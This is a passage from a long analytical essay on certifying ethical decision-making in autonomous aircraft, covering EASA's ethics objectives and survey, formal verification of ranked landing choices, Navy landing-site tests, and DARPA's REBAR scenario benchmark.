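These objectives vary considerably in strictness. ET-02 is close to a ban, because EASA does not consider a system with the potential to manipulate its users acceptable in aviation. Under ET-02, healthy reliance becomes overreliance when the user can no longer exercise oversight. For example, a pilot can rely on software to fly the approach while still noticing if it drifts off course, but is overreliant after they stop looking. By contrast, a company could meet ET-04 largely by showing that it has warned its developers about bias, which is weak evidence that the finished system is unbiased.

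EASA expects applicants to address robustness and transparency mainly through the technical parts of its framework. It considers questions about a system's effects on jobs, society and democracy to be beyond its powers, so other European or national authorities would judge the answers. EASA's accountability objectives cover whether outsiders can audit the system and how the company manages risk, but other parts of accountability fall outside its remit.

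### Assurance for components that learn

The ethics-based assessment would be worth little if nobody could tell how a learned component behaves. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA adds a second V for the data and the training, which makes a W. A camera system that recognises safe landing ground would go through roughly these steps:

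1. **Plan.** The applicant describes the whole learning process and how it fits with ordinary development assurance.
2. **Requirements.** The applicant records what the component must do, including how it will detect images unlike any in its training data.
3. **Conditions.** The applicant defines the operational design domain, a detailed version of the operational domain for the learned component. It gives a range for each relevant parameter, such as visibility, brightness, or blur from vibration.
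4. **Data.** The applicant sets quality requirements for the images, covering their origin, accuracy, labels and completeness, and keeps the test images independent of the training images.
5. **Training.** Developers train the model and check that it copes with new images and does not change its answer after a tiny change in the picture.
6. **Installation.** They transfer the model to the aircraft's computer and verify it again, since the transfer can alter its behaviour.

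The work continues after approval. The applicant decides in advance which data to record in service and sets thresholds that show when the design's assumptions no longer hold.

Completeness is the hardest part to demonstrate. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that the declared conditions contain no untested gaps, and suggests dividing them into small boxes and checking each one. If an engineer splits each parameter into ten bands, three parameters give a manageable 1,000 boxes, but twelve give a trillion, and most of those will never contain a real image.

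More testing does not solve this, because no finite set of tests can establish that a system behaves correctly across a very large range of inputs. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) gives this as the reason researchers have turned to mathematical proofs about neural networks.

If an applicant cannot fully meet the objectives for learning assurance or for explaining the model, EASA may accept extra safeguards in the system's architecture to compensate. It does not accept them for gaps in the ethics-based assessment.

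### What 231 aviation professionals thought

To inform its guidance, EASA surveyed aviation professionals about how they felt about AI at work. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports that the survey ran for three weeks, closed in January 2024, and drew 231 valid respondents, all of whom worked with AI or were affected by it. About 81% were men, and most had more than ten years' experience.

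Respondents read eight imagined scenarios and, for each, rated their comfort, their trust in the situation and their acceptance of it from 1 to 7. Berlenga calls the average of the three ratings the scenario's ethics-based assessment. For six scenarios, respondents also said whether the matter needed regulation.

| Scenario | Mean score out of 7 | Wanted regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic controllers lose skills because AI does their job | 3.62 | 89.2% |
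| AI monitors a pilot's body for signs of workload | 4.18 | 93.1% |
| AI assists with aircraft maintenance | 4.36 | Not asked |
| AI recognises speech in voice communications | 4.43 | 87.9% |
| AI can start a go-around (an abandoned landing) | 4.46 | Not asked |
| AI assigns crew to flights using personal data | 4.56 | 82.7% |
| A controller works in a team with AI | 4.71 | 98.3% |
| AI allocates airport terminals to airlines | 4.88 | 80.5% |

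The overall mean was 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7. Berlenga calls this slightly positive, but in one place gives the midpoint as 3.5. The midpoint is actually 4, so respondents were closer to neutral than a midpoint of 3.5 would suggest. Responses to the deskilling scenario were negative overall, because respondents doubted that controllers who no longer did the job could take over when the AI failed. Of those who answered the acceptance question for that scenario, 49% rejected the situation and 33% accepted it.

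Berlenga writes in the summary that two thirds of respondents did not accept at least one scenario, but the body of the report gives 171 out of 231, which is 74%. A single mildly negative rating among the eight scenarios was enough for a respondent to be counted, however. When Berlenga sorted the reasons people gave, 30% concerned the AI system itself, 28% its effects on people, 11% the use of data and only 6% a threat to aviation safety.

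Respondents were much surer about regulation. At least 80% wanted it in every scenario where they were asked about it, and EASA was the most common choice to oversee it. Support was highest, at 98.3%, for regulating accountability, part of which EASA places outside its remit.

The scenario about teamwork included a failure. An AI controller lets two aircraft get closer together than the rules allow, nobody is hurt, and investigators have to look into it. Respondents picked one party to hold responsible and one to hold accountable:

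| Party | Responsible | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Air navigation service provider, which deployed the AI | 34.2% | 39.0% |
| Designer of the AI | 22.9% | 13.0% |
| Approval or oversight authority | 15.6% | 27.3% |
| Manufacturer of the AI | 14.7% | 15.2% |
| Human controller | 12.6% | 5.6% |

The figures are shares of votes, so 39% of the votes on accountability went to the provider, although the summary describes the provider as 39% accountable. Very few respondents blamed the human controller, who was the end user. The provider's lead on responsibility depends partly on how the survey divided the options, because the designer and manufacturer together received 37.6%. On accountability, the provider received more votes than those two combined. More than a quarter of respondents would hold the authority accountable, which suggests that an authority that approves AI should expect the public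 to associate it with the results.

### Whether the assessment reaches the aircraft's choices

The objectives in Issue 2 mostly protect people who work with the system. ET-02, ET-05, ET-07 and ET-08 are about its users, and ET-03 mainly concerns personal data.

Suppose the landing software in Fisher's example picks the car park beside the school, and a pilot on board can overrule it. The applicant can show that the pilot is well trained, knows the software is AI and can oversee it. The software stores personal data lawfully, has no unfair bias that affects safety, and adds no noise or emissions. The applicant has then met most of the objectives without explaining why the software prefers the car park. An examiner could raise the risk to people on the ground under ET-06, because one of its questions is about direct effects on human health and physical integrity, but the rest of the ET-06 analysis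 is about energy, noise and emissions.

The ethics requirements that EASA has taken into rulemaking may go further. Waller lists three. The first is to avoid unfair bias, and his wording omits the earlier condition that the bias must affect performance or safety. The second repeats the ban on attachment, addiction and manipulation for Level 2 systems. The third, which is new, requires that a Level 2 system and the way its operator plans to use it have no "socially unacceptable characteristics".

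Regularly landing beside full schools would surely count as socially unacceptable. That phrase is much less useful for judging a choice between a small risk to a crowd and a large risk to two passengers, because reasonable people disagree about which is acceptable. An examiner would need a more precise test, and a company would need to know that test before designing the software.

EASA concentrates on users partly because, as Berlenga explains, it regards AI as a tool that supports people. Its survey therefore examined how people judge situations involving AI and did not treat the AI as a moral agent. The FAA similarly warns against personifying AI, but the two agencies draw different conclusions from this view. Berlenga also observes that people's views on ethics vary with their culture, values and professional background. EASA asked many people about concrete situations to get usable results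 despite that variation, and it wanted those results for guidance that would prevent injustice and human rights violations.

The focus on users also makes sense at Levels 1 and 2 because a person still makes or supervises the decision. A regulator can protect the quality of that decision by making sure the person stays skilled and attentive. Overreliance and deskilling are ethical problems here partly because they weaken the human judgement that certification has always depended on.

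The survey is less useful as evidence of what is right. Berlenga defines comfort as being relaxed and free from tension, trust as believing that something is safe and reliable, and acceptance as agreeing with and approving of it. Someone can be relaxed about an unfair arrangement, especially one that harms other people. The AI that allocates terminals received the highest comfort score, 5.17, even though its results were described as potentially biased. Respondents may have been at ease because no lives were at stake, but their comfort does not make the allocation fair. None of the eight scenarios included a question about whom an aircraft should put at risk.

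Some respondents wanted EASA to give ethics priority "like you do for safety". Another objected that the agency should never even suggest regulations on ethics, because in a democracy that is the job of elected assemblies. The objection has some merit, since EASA's staff are not elected. But elected legislators did require, in Article 108 of the AI Act, that aviation rules take account of risks to fundamental rights. This only partly answers the objection, because they did not say how an aircraft should rank landing sites.

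### When there is no user to protect

EASA built most of the assessment around a person, but Level 3 removes that person. EASA's roadmap divided the level into 3A, where a human can override the system's decisions, and 3B, where nobody can, for instance because a drone has lost its communication link. The agency noted that fully autonomous products might need a change to Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires human oversight.

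mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, describes another answer in the proposal, which is to add two new forms of oversight. In remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent technical system keeps watch instead of a person. This independent system resembles a run-time assurance monitor and has the same difficulty, because someone has to decide what it should forbid.

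The draft also makes a broad value judgement about safety. According to mefby, EASA proposes to let an AI system qualify for an assurance level one step lower than it would otherwise need if it demonstrably makes operations safer overall. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions. Giving credit for accidents avoided would be a considerable change, because aviation authorities have traditionally considered only what happens when a system fails. An overall gain in safety can still leave some people worse off, such as residents under a new drone route.

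Every application would still need the full ethics-based assessment, but the seven objectives from Issue 2 fit a Level 3B aircraft poorly. Four of them concern what users know, feel or can do, and this aircraft has no user in flight. Those four could still apply to maintenance staff or a control centre. For the flight itself, only the objectives on data protection, unfair bias, and harm to health and the environment would apply. Yet these are the aircraft that most need someone to examine the choice of landing site in advance.

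EASA has also not yet heard from most of the people such aircraft would fly over. Berlenga wrote in 2025 that a second survey, for the general public, would follow "in the coming months". In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA listed its recent work on AI but included neither that survey nor the second rule proposal due this year.

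## The case for proving that an aircraft chooses ethically

EASA's objectives give an examiner no direct way to check how an aircraft ranks landing sites. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster, computer scientists who worked together at the University of Liverpool, developed a method for doing so. Designers rank the possible harms by severity, build that ranking into the software that makes the aircraft's decisions, and prove mathematically that the software follows it. The company would submit the proof as part of its evidence for approval.

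Testing has the same limits here as it does for neural networks. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) argues that testing and simulation alone do not provide enough evidence to certify autonomous robots, including pilotless aircraft. A proof covers every situation that can arise in a mathematical model of the software, but it does not show how closely that model matches a real aircraft.

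### Checking a program against the Rules of the Air

The Liverpool work began with law. Pilots must follow the Rules of the Air, which in the British version of 2007 ran to about 15,000 words. In 2011, Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, reasoned that software replacing a pilot should make the decisions that a law-abiding pilot would make. They picked three rules that were clear enough to write in logic:

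- When two aircraft approach head-on and might collide, each turns right.
- Near an aerodrome, an aircraft makes all its turns to the left unless told otherwise.
- An aircraft does not taxi without permission.

The first two rules can conflict, which made them a harder test. Webster and colleagues used model checking, an automatic search through every state that a mathematical model can reach. An engineer states a property, and the model checker either confirms that it always holds or produces a sequence of events that breaks it. The first rule becomes:

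□(object approaching → direction = right)

The box means "at every moment from now on", and the arrow means "if this, then that".

The first model was a simple program that reacted to messages from a sensor unit, a navigation unit and air traffic control. Alerts could arrive at any moment, so the model checker had to consider every possible order. All three rules held, and each check took milliseconds.

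Webster and colleagues then wrote a more capable version as an agent, a program built from beliefs, goals and plans, all of which are stored as data. A belief is something the program treats as true, such as "an object is approaching", though it may be wrong. A goal is a state the program works towards. A plan has a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. For example, when the goal is to avoid an object and the aircraft is in normal flight, one plan sets the direction to the right. The agent had 44 plans, and checking a single rule now took minutes or hours.

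The team planted an ordinary programming mistake to test whether the method would catch it. They stopped giving collision avoidance priority over course correction, so the aircraft would begin turning right to avoid an object and then turn left to correct its course. The model checker found the fault when it tested the first rule. This is encouraging, although the team knew which rules they were going to check when they planted the mistake.

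The agent's beliefs also let the team handle a case where obeying the rule would be dangerous. Suppose the oncoming aircraft drops its left wing, a sign that it is about to turn left. If the unmanned aircraft turns right, both will move to the same side. The team added beliefs about the other aircraft's intentions and replaced the first rule with three properties, all of which the agent satisfied: turn left if the other aircraft intends to go left, turn right if it intends to go right, and turn right if its intention is unknown.

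Webster and colleagues saw no real conflict with the law, because pilots are expected to use judgement when they apply it. Still, the agent could pass only after the team rewrote the property. People had decided when breaking the rule was right, and the model checker confirmed that the program matched their decision. The later work on ethics has the same structure.

### From a veto to a ranking

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) credits Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology with the first working system for ethical reasoning in machines, an ethical governor for autonomous weapons. The governor intercepted each proposed use of lethal force and vetoed any that broke the laws of war or the rules of engagement.

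A veto is enough when doing nothing is acceptable, as it usually is for a weapon. An aircraft that is running out of fuel has to come down somewhere, and a governor that vetoed every imperfect site would leave it without a plan. In 2013, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, therefore built the governor into the agent and allowed it to breach ethical concerns when it had nothing better to do. Their prototype, Ethan, works as follows:

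1. **Normal plans.** The agent starts with ordinary plans, which the designers have already checked against the Rules of the Air.
2. **Request.** If no plan applies, or the plans it has tried are not working, the agent asks a separate planner for new ones. It sends the planner its goal and a list of ethical concerns, but keeps their ranking private.
3. **Labels.** The planner returns several plans, each labelled with the concerns it risks breaching.
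4. **Choice.** The agent compares the labels with its ethical policy and carries out the least bad plan.
5. **Retry.** If that plan fails, the agent takes the least bad of those it has not yet tried.

The general policy uses the ranking from Fisher's forced landing and adds damage to the aircraft, which ranks between harm to animals and damage to other property. Designers then turn this policy into a specific list for each phase of flight, because the same movement can be harmless in the air and dangerous on the ground. Each concern on the list has a rank, with 1 for the least serious.

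To compare two plans, the agent looks at the worst harm that each one risks and prefers the plan whose worst harm has the lower rank. If these ranks are equal, it prefers the plan with fewer concerns at that rank. If the numbers are equal too, it moves down a rank and compares again. Dennis and colleagues write the rule in two clauses that together amount to the following. Let nᵢ(p) be the number of concerns of rank i that plan p risks breaching. Plan p₁ is more ethical than plan p₂, written p₁ ≻ p₂, when there is some rank i for which

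nᵢ(p₁) < nᵢ(p₂), and nₖ(p₁) = nₖ(p₂) for every rank k > i.

If no rank separates the plans, they are equally ethical. The rule works like alphabetical order, where only the first letter that differs matters.

### Brake failure and low fuel

The team developed its test cases in discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In the first case, an unmanned aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. A crewed aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are runway lights on both sides, and an airport worker has strayed onto the ground to the right.

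| Option | Concerns at risk (rank) | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Damage to own aircraft (1), damage to airport hardware (2) | 2 |
| Turn right | Damage to own aircraft (1), collision with a person (3) | 3 |
| Continue straight on | Collision with a crewed aircraft (4) | 4 |

The agent turns left, since 2 is the lowest of the worst ranks.

In the second case, an aircraft receives a low-fuel warning and cannot find a safe place to land. All three options would break a rule against flying below 500 feet.

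| Option | Concerns at risk (rank) | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), 500-foot rule (2), own aircraft (1) | 4 |
| Field with people | Collision with people (5), 500-foot rule (2) | 5 |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), 500-foot rule (2) | 4 |

The agent rules out the field with people because it has a concern at rank 5. The other two options each have one concern at rank 4, so the agent compares them at rank 3, where the field with power lines has a concern and the road has none. The agent lands on the road, as the aircraft does in Fisher's forced-landing scenario.

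The general policy treats damage to the aircraft as worse than damage to property, whereas both cases rank damage to the aircraft as least serious. This reversal may be deliberate, and the agent would make the same choices either way. But if such a mismatch did change the agent's choices, a proof that the agent follows its specific ranks would not reveal it.

### What the team proved in 2013

The team carried out its proofs on a third case. An unmanned aircraft is cruising when an unknown aircraft approaches head-on, flown perhaps by a malicious intruder or a badly trained new pilot. The agent turns right, as the rules require, but the intruder is still on a collision course. The agent has no other lawful plan, so it asks the planner, which returns three:

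| Plan | Concerns at risk (rank) |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Rule on turning right (2) |
| Return to base | Collision with an aircraft (4) |
| Emergency landing | 500-foot rule (2), collision with objects on the ground (3), collision with an aircraft (4) |

The agent turns left first. When the intruder matches that turn as well, it returns to base, which works.

For the proofs, the team let the intruder appear or disappear at any point and let each plan succeed or fail. They then checked four properties of the same form:

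□(B concern(φ) → B others violate(L))

B means "the agent believes". The left side means that the agent's selected plan risks breaching the concern φ, and the right side means that every plan the agent has not yet tried would breach at least one concern on the list L.

| If the selected plan risks breaching | Every untried plan risks breaching at least one of |
|---|---|
| The rule on turning right | The rule on turning right, the 500-foot rule, objects on the ground, an aircraft |
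| The 500-foot rule | The 500-foot rule, objects on the ground, an aircraft |
| Objects on the ground | Objects on the ground, an aircraft |
| An aircraft | An aircraft |

All four held. Each proof explored 54 states of the model and took between 21 and 25 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer.

In this scenario, the agent therefore risks a ranked harm only when it believes that every untried plan risks one at least as bad. When the agent has only one plan left, this condition holds automatically because there are no other plans to compare.

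Proving the four properties also does not establish that the agent follows the full ordering rule. Suppose a faulty agent chose the emergency landing before trying to return to base. The landing is worse because it adds two concerns. But both plans risk a collision with an aircraft, so the faulty agent would still satisfy all four properties. Dennis and colleagues note that further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always selects the most ethical option. An examiner who received such a proof would need to check which properties it covered.

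The journal version, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), sets out a general theory of ethical plan selection. Its central claim is only that the agent chooses the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". In this version, an ethical policy is a pair, ⟨E, ≥⟩, where E is a finite set of principles, such as "do not harm people", and ≥ orders them by how bad it is to violate each, with ties allowed.

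The team also checked an emergency landing with four possible sites: an empty field, an empty public road, a field with power lines and a field containing people. Any of the four might be unavailable, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 combinations with at least one site available. The model checker checked these combinations and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft would land on the road only if it could not reach the empty field.

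### Which properties are worth proving

Proving that a machine always does the right thing is difficult when people disagree about what that is. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, suggest proving two more modest kinds of property: that the software correctly implements a given ethical theory, and that its designers gave it suitable rules, as shown through specific scenarios.

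They illustrate the first kind with a robot that tries to stop a person from walking into danger. The developers' test code of ethics was Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which require a robot to protect humans first, then obey them, then protect itself. They gave the robot's governor two or three possible tasks and every combination of comparisons between them. They proved, for instance, that the robot selected a task violating the third law only when all the other tasks violated the first or second. The proof did not address whether robots should follow Asimov's laws.

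The second kind matters because people can approve a set of rules without seeing what follows from it. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that applied the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that allows an action to have a bad side effect only if the bad effect is not the means of achieving the good one. The developers gave the lights being on a value of −1, because they use electricity, and people being safe a value of +10. In a fire at night, turning on the lights and evacuating comes to +9, so the house ought to do it. But people need light to find their way out, so the lights were a bad effect that was also the means to safety, and the software ruled out the evacuation.

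The developers had not foreseen this and at first disagreed on how to fix it. They now lean towards treating the electricity use as a later consequence of the lights being on, rather than as part of the route to safety. An aircraft's ethical policy could contain a similar unforeseen problem. A simple way to look for one is to check whether the aircraft always picks an empty field when it can reach one.

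### Choosing a landing site in Maryland

A study at the University of Maryland started from what examiners already expect of pilots. US Navy helicopter pilots have to show that they can land in places that nobody has prepared, in a course of 17 events and 36 flight hours. Their commanding officer must also come to trust their judgement. Costello and Xu, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making* (2021), interviewed senior officers, followed trainees and turned the pilots' checklist into eight yes-or-no tests:

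| Test | Requirement for an H-60 helicopter |
|---|---|
| Size | A circle 75 feet (23 metres) across |
| Slope | At most 5 degrees from front to back and 2 degrees from side to side |
| Obstructions | Nothing in the circle that would hinder a safe landing |
| Wind | A headwind of 2 to 20 knots and a crosswind below 5 knots |
| Power | A margin of 10% throughout the approach |
| Elevation | Below 3,000 feet |
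| Way in | A valid route to a hover over the site |
| Way out | A valid escape route if the landing has to stop |

Eight pass-or-fail tests give 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations of results, and a site is acceptable only if it passes all eight. If the site fails any test during the approach, the helicopter takes the escape route and looks for another site.

Costello and Xu would certify these limits and let the software choose within them. On an empty football field, for example, nobody could predict exactly where the helicopter would land, but every permitted spot would be acceptable. They tested the requirements with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a logical argument. It accepted one of 11 invented sites and rejected the other ten, each of which failed a single condition.

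Four naval commanders with the authority to qualify pilots agreed that the tests were sufficient, provided the assumptions behind them were valid. Much depends on those assumptions, which include having sensors that can judge the slope and tell a harmless bush from a dangerous one. Costello and Xu say they have not formally verified the whole specification, which would mean validating every assumption. They submitted the evidence to the officials who revise the Navy's airworthiness process.

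The study partly supplies the missing written account of what a good pilot does, and the people who assess pilots helped to write it. But the study does not rank bad options. When fuel runs low and no site has passed, the helicopter returns to base, which the damaged aircraft in Fisher's example cannot do. The eight tests also concern the safety of the landing itself, so a flat, clear sports field next to a full school could pass them all.

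### Labels, beliefs and contexts

The Liverpool proofs cover only what the agent does after the planner has labelled each plan. An agent that compares labels perfectly will still choose badly if the labels are wrong. In 2013 there was no working planner, so the team wrote the plans and labels by hand for each case.

One answer is to have software predict the harms. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes a governor with a "consequence engine", which estimates the likely results of each action before a set of ethical rules selects one. According to Dennis and Fisher's 2018 survey, Alan Winfield's group ran such engines on small laboratory robots, simulating how people and other robots nearby would move. Dennis and Fisher doubt that simulation can predict harms such as loss of privacy or free will. That limitation matters less for an aircraft,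 where the worst harms are physical, but predicting whether a field will still be empty when an aircraft reaches it is much harder than predicting movements in a laboratory.

False beliefs cause a related problem. If a camera misses people under trees, the planner may label their field as empty and the agent may land there, yet every property the team proved would still be true. Fisher accepts this limit in slides on the work, explaining that verifying an agent shows "what it tries to do and why it decided to try", not what the system does. People often judge pilots this way too, since a pilot who acted sensibly on a faulty instrument reading did not choose badly.

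That defence is reasonable for the choice itself, but it leaves the people under the trees unprotected. In 2018 Dennis and Fisher therefore proposed splitting the system into separate modules that gather evidence about each kind of harm and an "ethical arbiter" that makes the decision. Engineers could then prove that the arbiter follows its policy and test the accuracy of the evidence by other means. Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that this organises the problem but does not solve it.

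The agent must also identify its current context. The 2013 method assumes that the designers have listed every context, such as taxiing or landing, and that the aircraft is in only one at a time. If harm A ranks 1 and harm B ranks 2 in one context, while harm A ranks 1 and harm C ranks 2 in another, the agent has no basis for comparing B with C when the contexts overlap. For contexts that the designers never listed, Dennis and colleagues suggested that the aircraft could receive the relevant concerns from another agent representing its surroundings, but they left this idea to future work. The "unforeseen circumstances" in the paper's title are therefore limited to unexpected events within the kinds of situation that the designers listed.

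### Larger models and learned software

Fifty-four states is a tiny number for an aircraft, and the team left open how well the method would scale. Ghosh and Smith offer some newer evidence in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* (2025). With NASA funding, they adapted the Liverpool cases to an unmanned aircraft taking off from an airport with obstacles. They classified its actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, following deontic logic, the logic of duties. The model checker took about 60 milliseconds to establish that the aircraft had a way to take off with 3 obstacles, and about 74 milliseconds with 40.

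These times suggest that larger models need not be slow. However, the test has little ethical content, because the forbidden actions are those that lead into an obstacle, the software removes them before the check begins, and the aircraft never has to choose between two harms.

Another objection concerns speed in flight. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, a 2020 survey, observes that model checkers cannot yet handle dynamic change in real time. They do not need to if the agent is fixed. The model checker that the Liverpool team used is still current, and *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that it checks the actual code the agent will run, before operation and without slowing the agent down. The objection is stronger for a system whose values change as it learns from its users. Dennis and Fisher suggested in 2024 that such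 a system could recheck itself against standard scenarios and raise an alert if its preferences had drifted from ordinary ethics.

The method also requires the aircraft to make its decisions by explicit rules. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report on a workshop that Dennis and Fisher took part in, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues write that rule-based systems are often easier to understand and verify, while systems that learn from data usually cope better with large problems. They consider the question of how to assure autonomous systems unresolved. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends leaving high-level decisions to a rule-based agent so that engineers can verify them. In an aircraft, a neural network could then recognise the road and the field while a small agent chose between them. *Formal Raising* (2026) would apply ethical verification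 more broadly, throughout an AI's development.

### A tiny risk against a certain loss

The most serious flaw in the ranking itself is that it ignores probability. Dennis and colleagues say openly that they consider whether a plan breaches a concern and not to what degree. Suppose an aircraft with the low-fuel policy has two sites within reach:

- **The road.** Landing there is certain to destroy an electricity substation, which would cost €5 million to replace. The worst rank is 4.
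- **The field.** There is a 1 in 10 million chance of hitting a walker, and no other damage. The worst rank is 5.

The agent chooses the road because 4 is lower than 5. If a designer valued preventing a death at €10 million, the expected loss in the field would be €1 (€10,000,000 × 0.0000001), compared with €5 million on the road. An aircraft that kept following this policy would destroy ten million substations to avoid one expected death. Someone who rejects putting a price on life may still think a risk this small is worth taking.

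The rule can also increase the danger to people. For example, both sites might be fields with someone in them. In the first, the ground is smooth and the chance of hitting the person is 90%. In the second, the chance is 1 in 10 million, but the rough ground will damage the aircraft. Both plans have the same label at rank 5, so the agent compares the lesser harms. It picks the first field, where it will probably kill someone, because the second has an extra concern at rank 1. The number of people makes no difference either, because the rule counts breached concerns, not victims.

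A designer could fix both examples by telling the planner to ignore any risk below a threshold, such as one in a million. But choosing the threshold would be a value judgement, and the planner would treat a risk just above it the same as near-certain death.

Dennis and Fisher acknowledged in 2018 that researchers did not yet understand how far labels should include severity and uncertainty. Their proposed evidence modules could supply information about both, but the ordering rule would have to change to use it.

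Researchers have taken two approaches to the problem, one of which is to add probability to the checking. *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (2016), a University of Glasgow case study of an unmanned aircraft, argues for probabilistic model checking, which can calculate how likely an outcome is. It uses figures from small simulations in its model. Ghosh and Smith list the same technique as future work.

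Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025) account for probability when choosing between plans in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*. They write that earlier methods of ranking plans, including those of their co-author Dennis, "assume determinism", meaning that each action has one known result. They also find it inadequate to simply maximise expected value. If an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, ten injuries are as bad as one death, which few people would accept.

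Their alternative is to imagine looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes. An outcome gives grounds for regret if it violates a moral theory that another action could have respected, and if the chosen action was more likely than the other to violate that theory. The software selects the action with the lowest probability of such regret. For example, a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If the research fails, the company has nothing to regret, because it accepted a known risk for a good reason. If it makes the beauty product, it has grounds for regret because it missed a chance to save lives.

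In its simplest form, which treats harm to people and harm to property equally, this method would choose the field over the substation. The probability of regret is 1 in 10 million for the field and 100% for the road. By the same arithmetic, the aircraft would accept a 50% chance of killing someone to avoid certain damage to a fence, so designers would still have to give people priority. Kolker and colleagues allow moral theories to be ranked, but a strict ranking that put any risk to people first could bring back the original problem.

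Kolker and colleagues tested the method on a different dilemma, in which a diabetic man who has lost his insulin can steal his neighbour's. If he waits two hours for his next delivery, his chance of surviving is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If he steals, his own chances improve, but the neighbour has a 25% chance of dying. The software needs these probabilities in advance, just as it would need the chance of hitting a walker. It also needs a set of moral theories to apply, and they leave that choice to the people who must approve the system, including owners, regulators and those affected by it.

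## The case for scoring ethical conduct in simulated scenarios

A proof that an agent follows its ethical policy does not guarantee that the aircraft's camera will detect people under trees. Supporters of scenario-based evaluation would therefore test the whole aircraft by having its software fly through hundreds of simulated situations and scoring what it does. The method also suits neural networks because the software need not consist of explicit rules, and it produces a number that an authority can compare with a pass mark. Flight examiners similarly stage an engine failure to assess a pilot's judgement, which they cannot inspect directly.

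The main working example is the Reference Ethical Benchmark for Autonomy Readiness (REBAR), which appeared in May 2026. It was funded by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for ambitious early research for the US military. REBAR's developers considered existing work on robot ethics mostly qualitative and wanted scores that testers could compute and reproduce.

### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

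REBAR almost certainly belongs to a DARPA programme called ASIMOV, although its acknowledgements name only DARPA. The US software company Kitware (2024) announced a $3.9 million ASIMOV contract to break military values down into observable behaviour and test autonomous systems against hundreds of synthetic scenarios. REBAR takes the same approach and uses ASIMOV's terms, and its author list matches Kitware's lead researcher and partners. One of those partners, Duality AI, makes Falcon, the simulator REBAR uses.

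DARPA's call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), sets out the programme's aims. The agency wanted to measure both how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready a system is to handle it. It modelled this approach on technology readiness levels, a scale engineers have used since the 1970s to grade how close an invention is to practical use. DARPA chose autonomous weapons because it considered them the most demanding test case, and it hoped the approach would spread beyond defence.

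In December 2024 DARPA (2024) announced seven contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Saab and the University of New South Wales. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

DARPA set three measures for judging the benchmarks themselves:

| Measure | What it shows | DARPA's example | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The share of situations the benchmark can score correctly | 800 of 1,000, or 80% | 80% in the first year, 95% in the second |
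| Repeatability | How often nearly identical situations receive the same score | 30 of 50, or 60% | 68%, then 95% |
| Compactness | How far the inputs can shrink while keeping 90% of the coverage | 100 inputs cut to 40, or 2.5 | Not yet set |

A benchmark could be repeatable and still give the wrong score every time. DARPA relies on people to catch such errors. A government team independently checks the contractors' work, and an advisory group on ethical, legal and societal questions reviews how the tested systems behave.

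Another contractor, CoVar, represents ethical scenarios and the commander's intent as networks of linked facts, according to Duality AI (2025). CoVar's benchmark also uses the Falcon simulator, so if its result for a drone matched REBAR's, both could be wrong because of the same flaw in Falcon.

### How REBAR scores a flight

REBAR turns broad principles into scores in five steps:

1. **Break down the principles.** The US Department of Defense wants its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The developers split these five principles into 43 key attributes, then into 121 values, actions and behaviours, and finally into 135 observables, which a program can check in the record of a flight. One attribute is to avoid marking targets near bystanders. An observable for it might be the distance between the target and the nearest civilian when the drone marked it.
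2. **Rate the scenario.** A language model combined with explicit rules calculates how ethically difficult a scenario is and explains the rating.
3. **Generate variations.** Language models help turn written scenarios into large numbers of simulator settings, with different weather, light and people.
4. **Fly.** The drone's software flies each variation in Falcon and responds to the simulated scene.
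5. **Score the log.** Programs go through the record and check the observables. They compare where people really were with what the drone's vision system reported. An engineer can then distinguish a drone that overlooked a bystander from one that saw the bystander and marked the target anyway.

The difficulty rating in the second step comes from a table that gives every setting a number. The lowest number among a scenario's settings becomes its difficulty. In the developers' example, a flight with a rain level of 1 and a fog level of 2 has a difficulty of 20, because the rain has the lowest rating. Swapping the two levels also gives 20, because the fog then has the lowest rating.

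This rule limits credit, since a scenario counts as hard only if every setting is hard. It can also understate the difficulty, because a flight through dense fog with hardly any rain would receive the low rating for the rain.

### Why failing an easy test raises the score

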